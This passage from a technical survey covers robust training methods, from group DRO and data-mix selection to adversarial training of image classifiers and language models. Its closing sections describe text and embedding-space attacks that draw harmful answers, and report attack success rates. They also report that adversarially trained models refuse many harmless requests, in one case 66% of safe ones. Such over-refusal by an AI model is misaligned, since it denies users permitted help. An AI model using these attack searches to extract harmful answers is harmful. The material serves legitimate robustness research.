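LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested a method that uses class labels but no group labels, even for choosing settings. They trained a network normally, then retrained its last layer on held-out data, sampling the classes equally often. The table compares the method's worst-group accuracy, in per cent, with that of two alternatives.

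| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, balanced classes | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Last layer, balanced classes | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer, balanced groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

On average, balancing the classes achieved 94% of the worst-group accuracy of balancing the groups, while retraining the last layer without balancing achieved 76%.

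The composition of the data explains much of the pattern. In the held-out Waterbirds images, each class is already split evenly between land and water, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. In CivilComments, balancing the classes of the training data would bring the four groups close to even, with each making up between 19% and 31% of the data. In CelebA, however, it would raise the share of blond men only from 0.9% to about 3%, and in MultiNLI the classes are already balanced. Class balancing therefore works when the neglected group is a large part of a rare class, but it does little for a group that is rare within its own class.

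LaBonte and colleagues also split the training data in two at random, trained a model on one part, and retrained its last layer on the other with balanced classes. This raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data. They could not explain the improvement, but Hill and colleagues later traced the gains from last-layer retraining to better group balance in the held-out data.

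To help groups that class balancing does not, LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer on the held-out examples that the finished network classified differently from an earlier version of itself. This raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 73.7% to 83.9% and needed class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data. The method still required a few group labels for choosing settings.

### Two validation images per group

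Standard benchmarks have far more minority examples for tuning than many real projects would. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, tested several methods with very few minority examples. Most of its datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and each minority group made up 1% of them, or eight training and two validation images. The test sets were much larger. In the "symmetric" versions, a shortcut held for 98% of the images in each class. In the "asymmetric" versions, it held for 98% of one class and was uninformative within the other.

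The study ran each method that needs group labels twice, once with true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, a clustering method. SpRAy makes a heat map of the parts of each image that influenced the model's prediction, then clusters the heat maps. Similar maps suggest that the model used the same strategy. Delzer and Bender could not get usable labels this way on four of the nine dataset versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to pick out the clusters by eye. SpRAy grouped tissue images from two hospitals by whether a black bar covered part of the image, and CelebA images by background colour. These may have been real shortcuts, but they were not the ones the researchers had planted.

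The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for the cases where SpRAy did give usable labels. In Squares, the model judges the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. In Smiling, the shortcut is the opacity of a watermark. Camelyon17 contains the tissue images, whose stain colour differs between hospitals. In Follicles, a naturally imbalanced set with more minority images, the model judges the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the shortcut is their size. CFKD generates new training images and needs no group labels.

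| Dataset | Before correction | Group DRO, true labels | Group DRO, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 50.3 | 49.0 | 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 4.8 | 40.8 | 51.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 75.6 | 38.6 | 36.2 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 59.3 | 66.7 |

On Smiling, only 20% and 58% of the images that SpRAy assigned to the two minority groups belonged there, yet group DRO did far better with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the validation data. When a group has only two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right on 30% of the group has a 9% chance of getting both images right, so among 50 independent models of this quality, at least one would almost certainly score 100%.

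The methods with the most settings to tune were hurt most. One of them, RR-ClArC, penalizes a network for responding to the direction in its internal features that represents the shortcut. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, choosing its settings by validation accuracy worked about as well as choosing them at random. Group DRO had only one setting to tune in this study, which probably made its results steadier.

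### Regions with no examples

Reweighting changes how much existing examples count, so it has no effect on a region with no training examples. Such gaps are common in small samples. A group that makes up one in a thousand inputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. JTT, EIIL and clustering can't find these missing groups either, because they all choose among the training examples.

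If the type of bird matches the background in every training image, a rule based on the bird and a rule based on the background fit the data equally well. The network may still learn features of both, as Kirichenko and colleagues found when they replaced the backgrounds with grey. But the training data doesn't show which features to rely on, so that information has to come from elsewhere. LaBonte and colleagues mention two methods that train several predictors to disagree, in the hope that one of them uses the right feature. Someone then has to decide which one does. These methods are designed for data with no minority examples and do worse when there are some.

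CFKD can add examples to an empty group. A generative model alters each training image until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If not, CFKD adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. If the classifier relies on the background, for example, the generative model might turn a landbird on land into a landbird on water, which belongs to the empty group. In Delzer and Bender's study, CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups on six of the nine dataset versions.

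In that study, a network trained on balanced data stood in for a human expert as the teacher, so CFKD replaces group labels with another form of supervision. It reduced performance on the worst group in the asymmetric Camelyon17 data, and Delzer and Bender could not find out why because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue images were realistic. The generative model also learns from the same training images as the classifier, so it may be able to combine a landbird with a lake if it has seen both, but it is unlikely to produce a kind of bird that appears in none of those images.

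## Regions in language-model training: text domains, user groups and problem difficulty

Language models usually go through several stages of training, and researchers have tried worst-region methods at each. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, and the regions are kinds of text. In preference training, it learns which answers people prefer, and the regions are groups of people or kinds of prompt. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, it attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and the regions are levels of difficulty.

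Raw losses are rarely comparable between such regions, so most of these methods replace the loss with a different measure, such as how far the model falls short of another model or how fast it is improving. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of regions, because it can shift training from what the model does worst to what it can learn most easily.

### Topics in a collection of text

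Adding training text from one domain can make a language model worse on another. In *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*, Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Yelp reviews, and its perplexity on new reviews was 32. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. When the researchers added news until reviews made up only 10% of the training sentences, perplexity on reviews rose to 43.

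The model processed each sentence separately, so at the start of a sentence it had no context to distinguish a review from a news story. It had to split its probability between the two, and ordinary training gives news about nine tenths. Because this conflict between the two domains comes from missing information, it should be much smaller when the model has a page of the same review as context.

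CVaR over single sentences worsened results, with perplexities above 80, because the hardest sentences can be garbled and resemble no real kind of text. Oren and colleagues therefore clustered the sentences into ten topics. In their method, topic CVaR, the opponent can change only the mix of topics and can raise each topic's share by at most a factor of $1/\alpha$.

They also replaced the loss with an estimate of regret, because some topics are harder to predict than others. The regret on a topic $z$ is the average, over its sentences $x$, of

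$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p_\theta(x).$$

Here $p(x \mid z)$ is the true probability of the sentence within its topic, and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives it.

Suppose, for example, that every review is one of two equally likely sentences and every news item is one of four other equally likely sentences. The model only has to learn how much probability to give to reviews.

| Objective | Probability given to reviews | Regret on reviews | Regret on news |
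|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 10% reviews | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Worst topic by raw loss | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.41 |
| Worst topic by regret | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With raw loss, news gets twice as much probability as reviews only because four sentences are harder to predict than two. In the real experiment, topic CVaR with raw loss concentrated almost entirely on news.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a real topic, so Oren and colleagues estimated it for each topic with the loss of a simple model that predicted each word from the previous one. These models are far from the best possible, but an error that is the same for every topic cancels out when topics are compared.

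When reviews made up 10% of the training data, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, about half the increase caused by the added news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were absent from the training data. Ordinary training remained better on common news sentences. When the training data were all reviews, guarding against a shift to any fifth of the data raised perplexity by only about 2 points.

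### DoReMi: choosing the data with a small model

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose a large model's training data rather than to train the model itself. Their main dataset was the Pile, a collection of text from 22 domains, including web pages, Wikipedia, GitHub and scientific papers. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the ordinary way on an initial mix of domains.
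2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO, and record the average weight that each domain receives during training.
3. Train the large model in the ordinary way on data sampled in proportion to those weights.

The proxy's objective uses excess loss, the difference between its own loss and the reference model's:

$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_i q_i \big[ L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \big],$$

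where $L_i$ is the average loss per token on domain $i$ (a token is a word or part of a word). This is regret with an actual model standing in for the best possible one. A domain gets more weight when the reference model predicts it well and the proxy does not, which suggests that the proxy still has something to learn there. When Xie and colleagues used only the proxy's loss, or only the reference model's, the resulting mix produced a less accurate model.

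Two models with 280 million parameters each were enough to choose the data mix for a model with 8 billion, using 8% of the compute needed to train the large model. The chosen mix raised the large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 points. After 75,000 training steps, the large model matched the accuracy that a model trained on the default mix reached after 200,000.

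The table gives the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. For the 1-billion-parameter models, the reference and proxy were also that size.

| Model | Worst domain | Average over domains | Domains improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, default mix | 1.71 | 1.64 | |
| 8 billion, DoReMi mix | 1.46 | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |
| 1 billion, default mix | 1.94 | 1.87 | |
| 1 billion, DoReMi mix | 1.92 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
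| 1 billion, the proxy itself | 2.11 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |

The 8-billion-parameter model improved on every domain, including those whose share of the training data fell, such as arXiv papers, which dropped from 10.5% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable text, learns little from very unpredictable text, and applies what it learns from the text in between to the rest. The trade-off argument fails here because the default mix had not produced the best average that the compute budget allowed.

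The worst domain and the average improved by almost the same amount, so DoReMi seems to have found a mix that improves training in general rather than one that specifically protects a weak domain. The last row also counts against group DRO as a training method, because the larger proxy, which was trained with it, did worse than ordinary training on every domain. The proxy's weights still gave a useful mix. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy did worse because it reweighted the losses, whereas the main model resampled the data.

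DoReMi's data mix has been hard to reproduce. With the 280-million-parameter proxy, DoReMi raised the share of Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, from 11% to 61%. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, it favoured a different web collection. *Adaptive Data Optimization* (2024) lists DoReMi weights that instead lower Pile-CC's share, from its natural 18% to 14%, and notes that these weights differ from the original ones.

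A broader comparison in *Aioli* (Chen, 2024) found that no existing method for choosing a data mix consistently beat simple stratified sampling on average perplexity, and that some did up to 6.9 points worse. The paper attributes this to inaccurate assumptions about how the loss depends on the mix. The comparison does not show whether these methods help the worst domain, but it weakens the case for using them to improve average performance. DoReMi was still used for comparison in 2026, for instance in *GEM* (2026), which proposes another way to curate training data.

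### Tasks that improve slowly

A kind of text can be useful without being what anyone wants the model to be good at. Fan, Glarou and Jaggi (2025), in *GRAPE*, therefore separate the domains that supply the training data from the tasks on which the model should do well. Their method keeps one set of weights for each and needs no reference model. It measures progress on task $n$ by the relative fall in its loss over one training step:

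$$r_n = \frac{L_n(\theta_t) - L_n(\theta_{t+1})}{L_n(\theta_t)}.$$

Every 100 steps, the method raises the weights of the tasks that are improving most slowly. It then raises the shares of the domains whose gradients would help those tasks. With seven domains and six tasks, this requires about 15% more gradient computations.

Fan and colleagues trained models with 125 million and 700 million parameters and report better performance than the alternatives on six reasoning benchmarks. They also used the method to choose a mix of widely spoken languages for modelling eight languages with little available text, and report better results than with other mixes.

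They argue that dividing by the current loss accounts for differences in difficulty, but it does so only partly. A task may improve slowly because training favors other tasks, or because its loss is already about as low as it can go. In the second case, $r_n$ is close to zero, so the task gains weight even though the extra weight can barely reduce its loss.

### Groups of people with different preferences

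After pretraining, developers often show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train the model to favour the preferred one. Averaging over everyone's choices favours the views of the largest group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) apply group DRO to this kind of training in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*.

They abbreviate their method as GRPO, but in most work on reasoning models, GRPO means Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used form of reinforcement learning in which a "group" is a set of attempts at one problem. Group Relative Policy Optimization has no worst-case objective.

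Group Robust Preference Optimization builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate model of what people like. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right] \right).$$

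Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The loss is low when training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The robust version minimizes the average loss of the group where that loss is highest, and updates the group weights multiplicatively as usual. A group can be a set of people or a kind of prompt, such as mathematics questions or requests for harmful information.

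In this method the prompt also identifies the user's group, so one model can give different groups different answers. The remaining problem is that some groups have less data or are harder to learn. In a product without this information, the groups' preferences would conflict again.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions about politics, religion and other subjects, with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most popular one and the rejected answer was a random alternative. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, with a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss. Over five runs, the robust version had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than the ordinary version, and its losses varied less between countries.

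The two weakest groups were Egypt and Japan, if the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them. Japan had the most data of the five, so weighting the countries by size would have missed the problem. The training targeted each country's most popular answer, so it did not help people who disagree with the majority in their country.

The researchers acknowledge that the method has little benefit when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that it often improves performance on the worst group while lowering it on average or for the best group. They provide a setting that interpolates between the two objectives, but leave open how to choose it.

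Disagreement within a group also affects the comparison between groups. The lowest possible average DPO loss on a question is about 0.20 if 95% of a group's members prefer one answer to the other, and about 0.67 if only 60% do. Training that emphasizes high-loss groups can therefore give a divided group more weight even if the model already represents its preferences as well as it can.

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, does not rely on group labels. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, describe it as fitting a mixture of reward models to the comparisons, each representing one pattern of preferences. It then looks for the model whose lowest expected reward across these patterns is as high as possible:

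$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward function for pattern $u$, and the last term keeps the model close to its starting point. Unlike the method of Ramesh and colleagues, this method gives everyone the same model with no information about who is asking, so its answers have to be compromises.

Finding the worst-off group this way requires comparing rewards between groups, which the data alone do not justify. Each group's choices can be used to estimate only the differences between rewards within that group. Adding 5 to every reward in one group's function would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but could stop that group from ever counting as the worst off. The result therefore depends on how the designers set a common zero and scale.

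### Balls around preferences and spans of text

The preferences of future users may differ from those in the training data in ways that no list of groups captures. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 therefore use balls, as other kinds of DRO do. Sahu and Wells start from REBEL, an algorithm that samples two answers from the model and computes the difference in their rewards. It then trains the model to minimize the squared error between this difference and the change in the answers' relative log-probability.

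Their robust version minimizes the worst-case squared error over a ball around the data. A Wasserstein ball leads to a penalty on the size of the gradient, while KL and chi-square balls reweight the pairs of answers as they would any other examples. For simplified models with linear rewards and good coverage of the data, they prove that the squared error of the parameters can shrink at the same rate as in non-robust training in favourable cases, which is $d/n$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ examples.

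In their experiments, these methods did better than earlier robust and non-robust ones on mixtures of preferences that were absent from training. The KL and chi-square versions may still be vulnerable to wrong rewards, as other DRO methods are to wrong labels.

*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) applies distributionally robust optimization within single answers. A long solution to a mathematics problem has many routine steps and a few that determine the approach. The method cuts each answer into at most eight spans, starting new ones at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%. It then applies a KL or chi-square ball to the spans' average losses.

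They trained Llama3-8B on 10,000 mathematics examples and compared the result with Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), the non-robust method they started from. The figures show percentage accuracy. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, MATH-500 has harder competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

| Test | RTO | KL ball | Chi-square ball | Chi-square ball over whole answers |
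|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.2 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 | |
| MATH-500 | 18.0 | 18.8 | 22.4 | 18.6 |
| GPQA | 26.3 | 26.3 | 27.3 | 25.8 |

Dividing the answers into spans made the most difference on MATH-500. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on GSM8K's training problems and tested on its test problems, so there was little shift. RTO scored 80.2%, and the robust versions scored 80.1% and 79.8%. This is the desired pattern, with gains under a shift and almost no loss without one. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and the 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to 22 questions.

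It is also unclear what the ball protects against. Users send prompts, not spans of answers, so a worst case over spans does not describe any change in what users will ask. The loss here mainly measures how much worse a step turned out than the model's training signal had predicted. The method learns more from steps that fall further short of the prediction, which may help for reasons that have little to do with distribution shift.

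### Bands of difficulty in reasoning

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives every problem the same weight and the same number of attempts. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) change each of these in turn in their ICML paper, *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*.

The starting point is Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes several attempts at each problem, four in this study, and earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The algorithm subtracts the problem's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

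Panaganti and colleagues sort the problems into ten bands by how often the model has recently solved them within eight attempts. Problems move between bands as the model improves. One method, Prompt-GDRO, multiplies the advantages in each band by a weight that grows exponentially with the band's smoothed average loss. The other, Rollout-GDRO, instead varies the number of attempts per problem, keeping the average at four.

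The reallocation is based on a standard result about sampling. If the training signal from one attempt has variance $v_b$ in band $b$, the total noise is lowest when the number of attempts per problem is proportional to $\sqrt{v_b}$. Suppose half the problems have a variance of 1 and the other half a variance of 9. Giving every problem four attempts results in an average variance of 1.25. Giving the low-variance problems two attempts each and the high-variance problems six reduces it to 1.

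The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts, with the relative gain in brackets.

| Model size | Ordinary training | Reweighted problems | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 (+9.7%) | 56.1 (+10.6%) |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 (+13.1%) | 62.3 (+10.6%) |
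| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 (+9.0%) | 67.8 (+9.2%) |

The gains are 5 to 7 percentage points, with no steady trend across model sizes. Average accuracy per attempt also rose on all six benchmarks, for both methods and all three models. These results come from the best checkpoint of each run, and the models are small by 2026 standards. Panaganti and colleagues did not test the two methods together.

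### Worst case or curriculum?

The method improved performance on every benchmark, which is unexpected for worst-case training under the trade-off argument. It appears to work mostly as a curriculum, directing training to the problems from which the model can currently learn most.

Problems that the model never solves provide no training signal. If all four attempts at a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and giving the problem a larger weight has no effect. A set of four attempts contains both successes and failures 88% of the time for a problem that the model solves half the time, but only 19% of the time for one that it solves 5% of the time.

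The loss that sets the weights is mostly the negative of the advantages, which average zero for each problem by construction. On fresh attempts, the loss is therefore close to zero whether the model usually solves the problem or usually fails, so it doesn't measure the failure rate either. Differences in loss between bands come from how the model has changed since it made the attempts and from a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

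Early in training, the weights favored bands of problems that the model solved more often than the typical training problem, which Panaganti and colleagues call the "learnable frontier". Only the largest model's weights later shifted slightly towards problems harder than the typical one. For the smallest model, about 45% of the problems were still in the lowest band at the end of training. An opponent maximizing the failure rate would have put its weight on that band throughout.

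Rollout-GDRO is even further from worst-case training, although the paper calls its allocator an adversary. The square-root rule minimizes the average noise over all problems, without giving the worst band special priority.

A small additional test of Prompt-GDRO on MATH, a set of competition problems, provides some direct evidence of a benefit for weak regions. Accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training, 37.7% with a simpler form of group DRO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO's weighting. A curriculum can therefore help the worst group, as long as the model sometimes solves that group's problems.

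Extra attempts can help more than extra weight on the hardest problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, making twelve attempts instead of four raises the chance of at least one success from 19% to 46%, and training can reinforce each success. Neither method helps on a problem that the model never solves.

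## Adversarial training: searching for the worst input

Adversarial training changes the training examples instead of reweighting them. Before each update, a search procedure alters the inputs to make the current model fail. The model then trains on the altered inputs, most of which are not in the original data.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form. They were responding to a weakness of image classifiers: a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a network misclassify a picture that it had got right. The trainer first fixes a set $S$ of permitted changes, such as all those that alter each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$, and then solves

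$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} \; \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big].$$

Adversarial training takes the maximum loss around each example and then averages over the examples, so each region is still weighted by its share of the data. On Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land would make up 1.2% of the weight in the objective, as in ordinary training.

The usual procedure for finding a bad $\delta$ starts from a random permitted change, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest permitted change if the step went too far, and repeats. The loss of a neural network has many peaks, so the search could miss the highest one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the peaks it reached were all about equally high. This suggests that the search is reliable, but it can't rule out an isolated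 higher peak. If the loss really is small for every change in $S$, no change in $S$ can fool the network, though a change outside $S$ still might.

### The link to distributionally robust optimization

A $W_\infty$ ball allows every example to move by at most $\varepsilon$ while keeping its label, so adversarial training is DRO with that ambiguity set. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) analysed the version already described for Wasserstein balls, which replaces the fixed limit on movement with a penalty weighted by $\gamma$. The penalty makes the worst change easier to find. If the loss is smooth, its upward curvature is limited. A penalty such as squared distance, multiplied by a large enough $\gamma$, curves upwards more sharply than the loss, so the loss minus the penalty has a single peak that simple uphill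 steps will find. With a fixed limit, finding the worst change is NP-hard for the common networks built from ReLU units, whose loss has kinks.

The penalty on movement also gives a certificate, an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For any $\gamma$, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ is at most $\gamma\rho$ plus the average, over the examples, of the highest loss the opponent can reach after subtracting the penalty. If $\gamma = 2$, $\rho = 0.1$ and the average is 0.5, the worst-case loss is at most 0.7. But a large $\gamma$ penalizes movement heavily, so the method of Sinha and colleagues guarantees only small to moderate robustness. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

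Creating inputs also avoids one weakness of reweighting, which has little effect once a model fits all its training examples. A network can fit every original image and still have a high loss on altered versions, so it can still learn from them.

### Why resistance might cost accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification task in which no model can be both highly accurate and highly resistant to altered inputs. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ for 95% of examples and $-y$ for the rest. There are also many weak features, each normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

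With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, each weak feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An opponent who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of the weak features from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which makes the sign of their average almost always wrong. The strong feature, at 1 or −1, barely changes.

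| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Accuracy on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't avoid the conflict. Suppose an example has label $y$ and a strong feature that points to $y$, but the opponent has shifted its weak features to point to $-y$. An unaltered example with label $-y$ can look the same if its strong feature happens to be wrong. Any classifier must treat the two alike, so if it predicts $y$, it is right about the altered example and wrong about the unaltered one. Since 95% of altered examples are of this kind but only 5% of unaltered ones are, each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of accuracy on altered inputs. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% on altered inputs, and one with 96% gets at most 76%.

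More data doesn't help, because the limit holds even for a classifier built from the exact distribution. The conflict arises because the opponent has erased the difference between two cases with different correct answers.

In experiments on real images, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits. The benefit shrank as the training set grew, and eventually adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy. The altered images act as useful extra examples when data is scarce. But adversarial training also stops the network from using fragile features, which can improve ordinary accuracy when there is plenty of data.

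### Separation, data and model size

The constructed example depends on the size of the permitted change. The two classes differ by 0.06 on each weak feature, and the opponent can move each feature by exactly that much. If inputs with different labels always lay more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a classifier that gave each input the label of the nearest class would be perfectly accurate, and no change of size $\varepsilon$ would alter its answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that common image datasets are separated in this way, so accuracy and resistance need not conflict on natural data.

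That is a good reply to the claim that a trade-off must exist, but it doesn't show that training can find a classifier that avoids one. Tsipras and colleagues themselves argue that even if a perfect classifier exists, a network may get part of its accuracy from fragile features and lose that part when it can no longer use them.

Extra data may help the network find better features. The method in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinary model to label additional inputs, then trains a second model to give the same answers on those inputs and on altered versions of them. The additional inputs are cheap because they need no human labels, and training on the first model's answers keeps the second model's answers similar on unaltered inputs.

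Mądry and colleagues also found that networks had to be considerably larger to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images. A boundary that stays some distance from every example can be much more complicated than one that only separates the classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, their best network still classified only 46% of altered images correctly, compared with more than 89% on handwritten digits.

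### TRADES: a dial between the two goals

Adversarial training mixes two kinds of failure, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate. A classifier fails on an input within the permitted change either because it was wrong to begin with, or because it was right but the input lies close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to cross it. Hence

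$$\text{robust error} = \text{ordinary error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

If a classifier gets 10% of inputs wrong and another 30% are right but too close to the boundary, its robust error is 40%. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term. For labels of 1 and −1, a model score $f(x)$ whose sign is the prediction, and a smooth loss $\varphi$ that falls as its argument rises, it solves

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ \varphi\big(f(x)\,y\big) + \max_{x'} \varphi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big) \Big],$$

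where $x'$ ranges over the permitted versions of $x$. The left-hand term rewards correct answers. The right-hand term rewards giving $x'$ the same answer as $x$, whether or not that answer is correct. It does not involve the label, which is why TRADES combines easily with unlabelled data. A large $\lambda$ favours ordinary accuracy, and a small one favours resistance.

An example by Zhang and colleagues shows the two extremes of the trade-off. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no ordinary error, but every input is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 50% on both measures. The TRADES solution approaches the first classifier as $\lambda$ grows and the second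 as $\lambda$ shrinks. It is doubtful that anyone should want the second, since a permitted change here can move an input to a point with a different correct label.

On real images, TRADES reached about 57% accuracy against attackers with full access to the network, compared with at most about 47% for a set of earlier defences. Such figures overstate a model's resistance when the attack searches poorly, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines this problem in TRADES.

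The 46% and 57% are historical results, and they don't show how much of the remaining gap is unavoidable. In 2026, studies of language models find little loss on tests of knowledge, but often find that the models refuse substantially more harmless requests.

### Language models have no natural distance

Text has no obvious set of small changes that preserve the correct answer. A word cannot be changed by 1% the way a pixel can. Adding "not" to a prompt can reverse its meaning, while translating the prompt can change every word and keep the meaning.

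Researchers mostly get round this by fixing what the answer must not be. Given a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat y$, the search looks for a change $\delta$ that makes $\hat y$ as likely as possible, and training then minimizes

$$\log p_\theta(\hat y \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta).$$

A model could do well on this objective by refusing everything, so trainers usually add ordinary conversations or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

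The search can change either the text of a prompt or numbers inside the model. Searching over text produces prompts that someone could send, but the number of possible word combinations is enormous. Continuous adversarial training instead changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model converts tokens into. These numbers can change by small amounts in any direction, so the search can use the same uphill steps as for images. Latent adversarial training does the same to the activations of hidden layers, deeper in the network. In both methods, the altered numbers may not correspond to any possible prompt, so resistance to them protects users only if it carries over to text.

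### What each search costs

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) compared two continuous methods, CAT and CAPO, with R2D2, a method that searches over text. R2D2 needed 2,570 passes through the network to create one altered example, while the continuous methods needed 20. Over a whole training run, R2D2 used about 166 million passes, compared with 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT.

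Robustness carried over to text attacks. On Zephyr-7B, a text-search attack succeeded on 75% of harmful requests before training and on none after training with either continuous method. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under text attacks, though the p-value implies that they had only about four models.

The search that used less compute also did less damage. Of 40 harmless requests such as "Tell me a story", Zephyr-7B answered all 40 before adversarial training, 39 after CAT, 29 after CAPO and 17 after R2D2. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the R2D2 model scored 61.7% and the CAT model 56.7%, so R2D2 would look less damaging on that test alone. But the researchers ran MMLU without the formatting that marks a conversation, and the R2D2 model refused mainly when that formatting was present.

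In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked R2D2 training on a different 7-billion-parameter model. The "fixed" and "fresh" columns give the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. The fixed prompts were reused throughout training, while a text search generated fresh ones against each version of the model.

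| Training step | Fixed prompts | Fresh prompts | Safe requests refused | Clearly helpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% | 15% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% | 25% |

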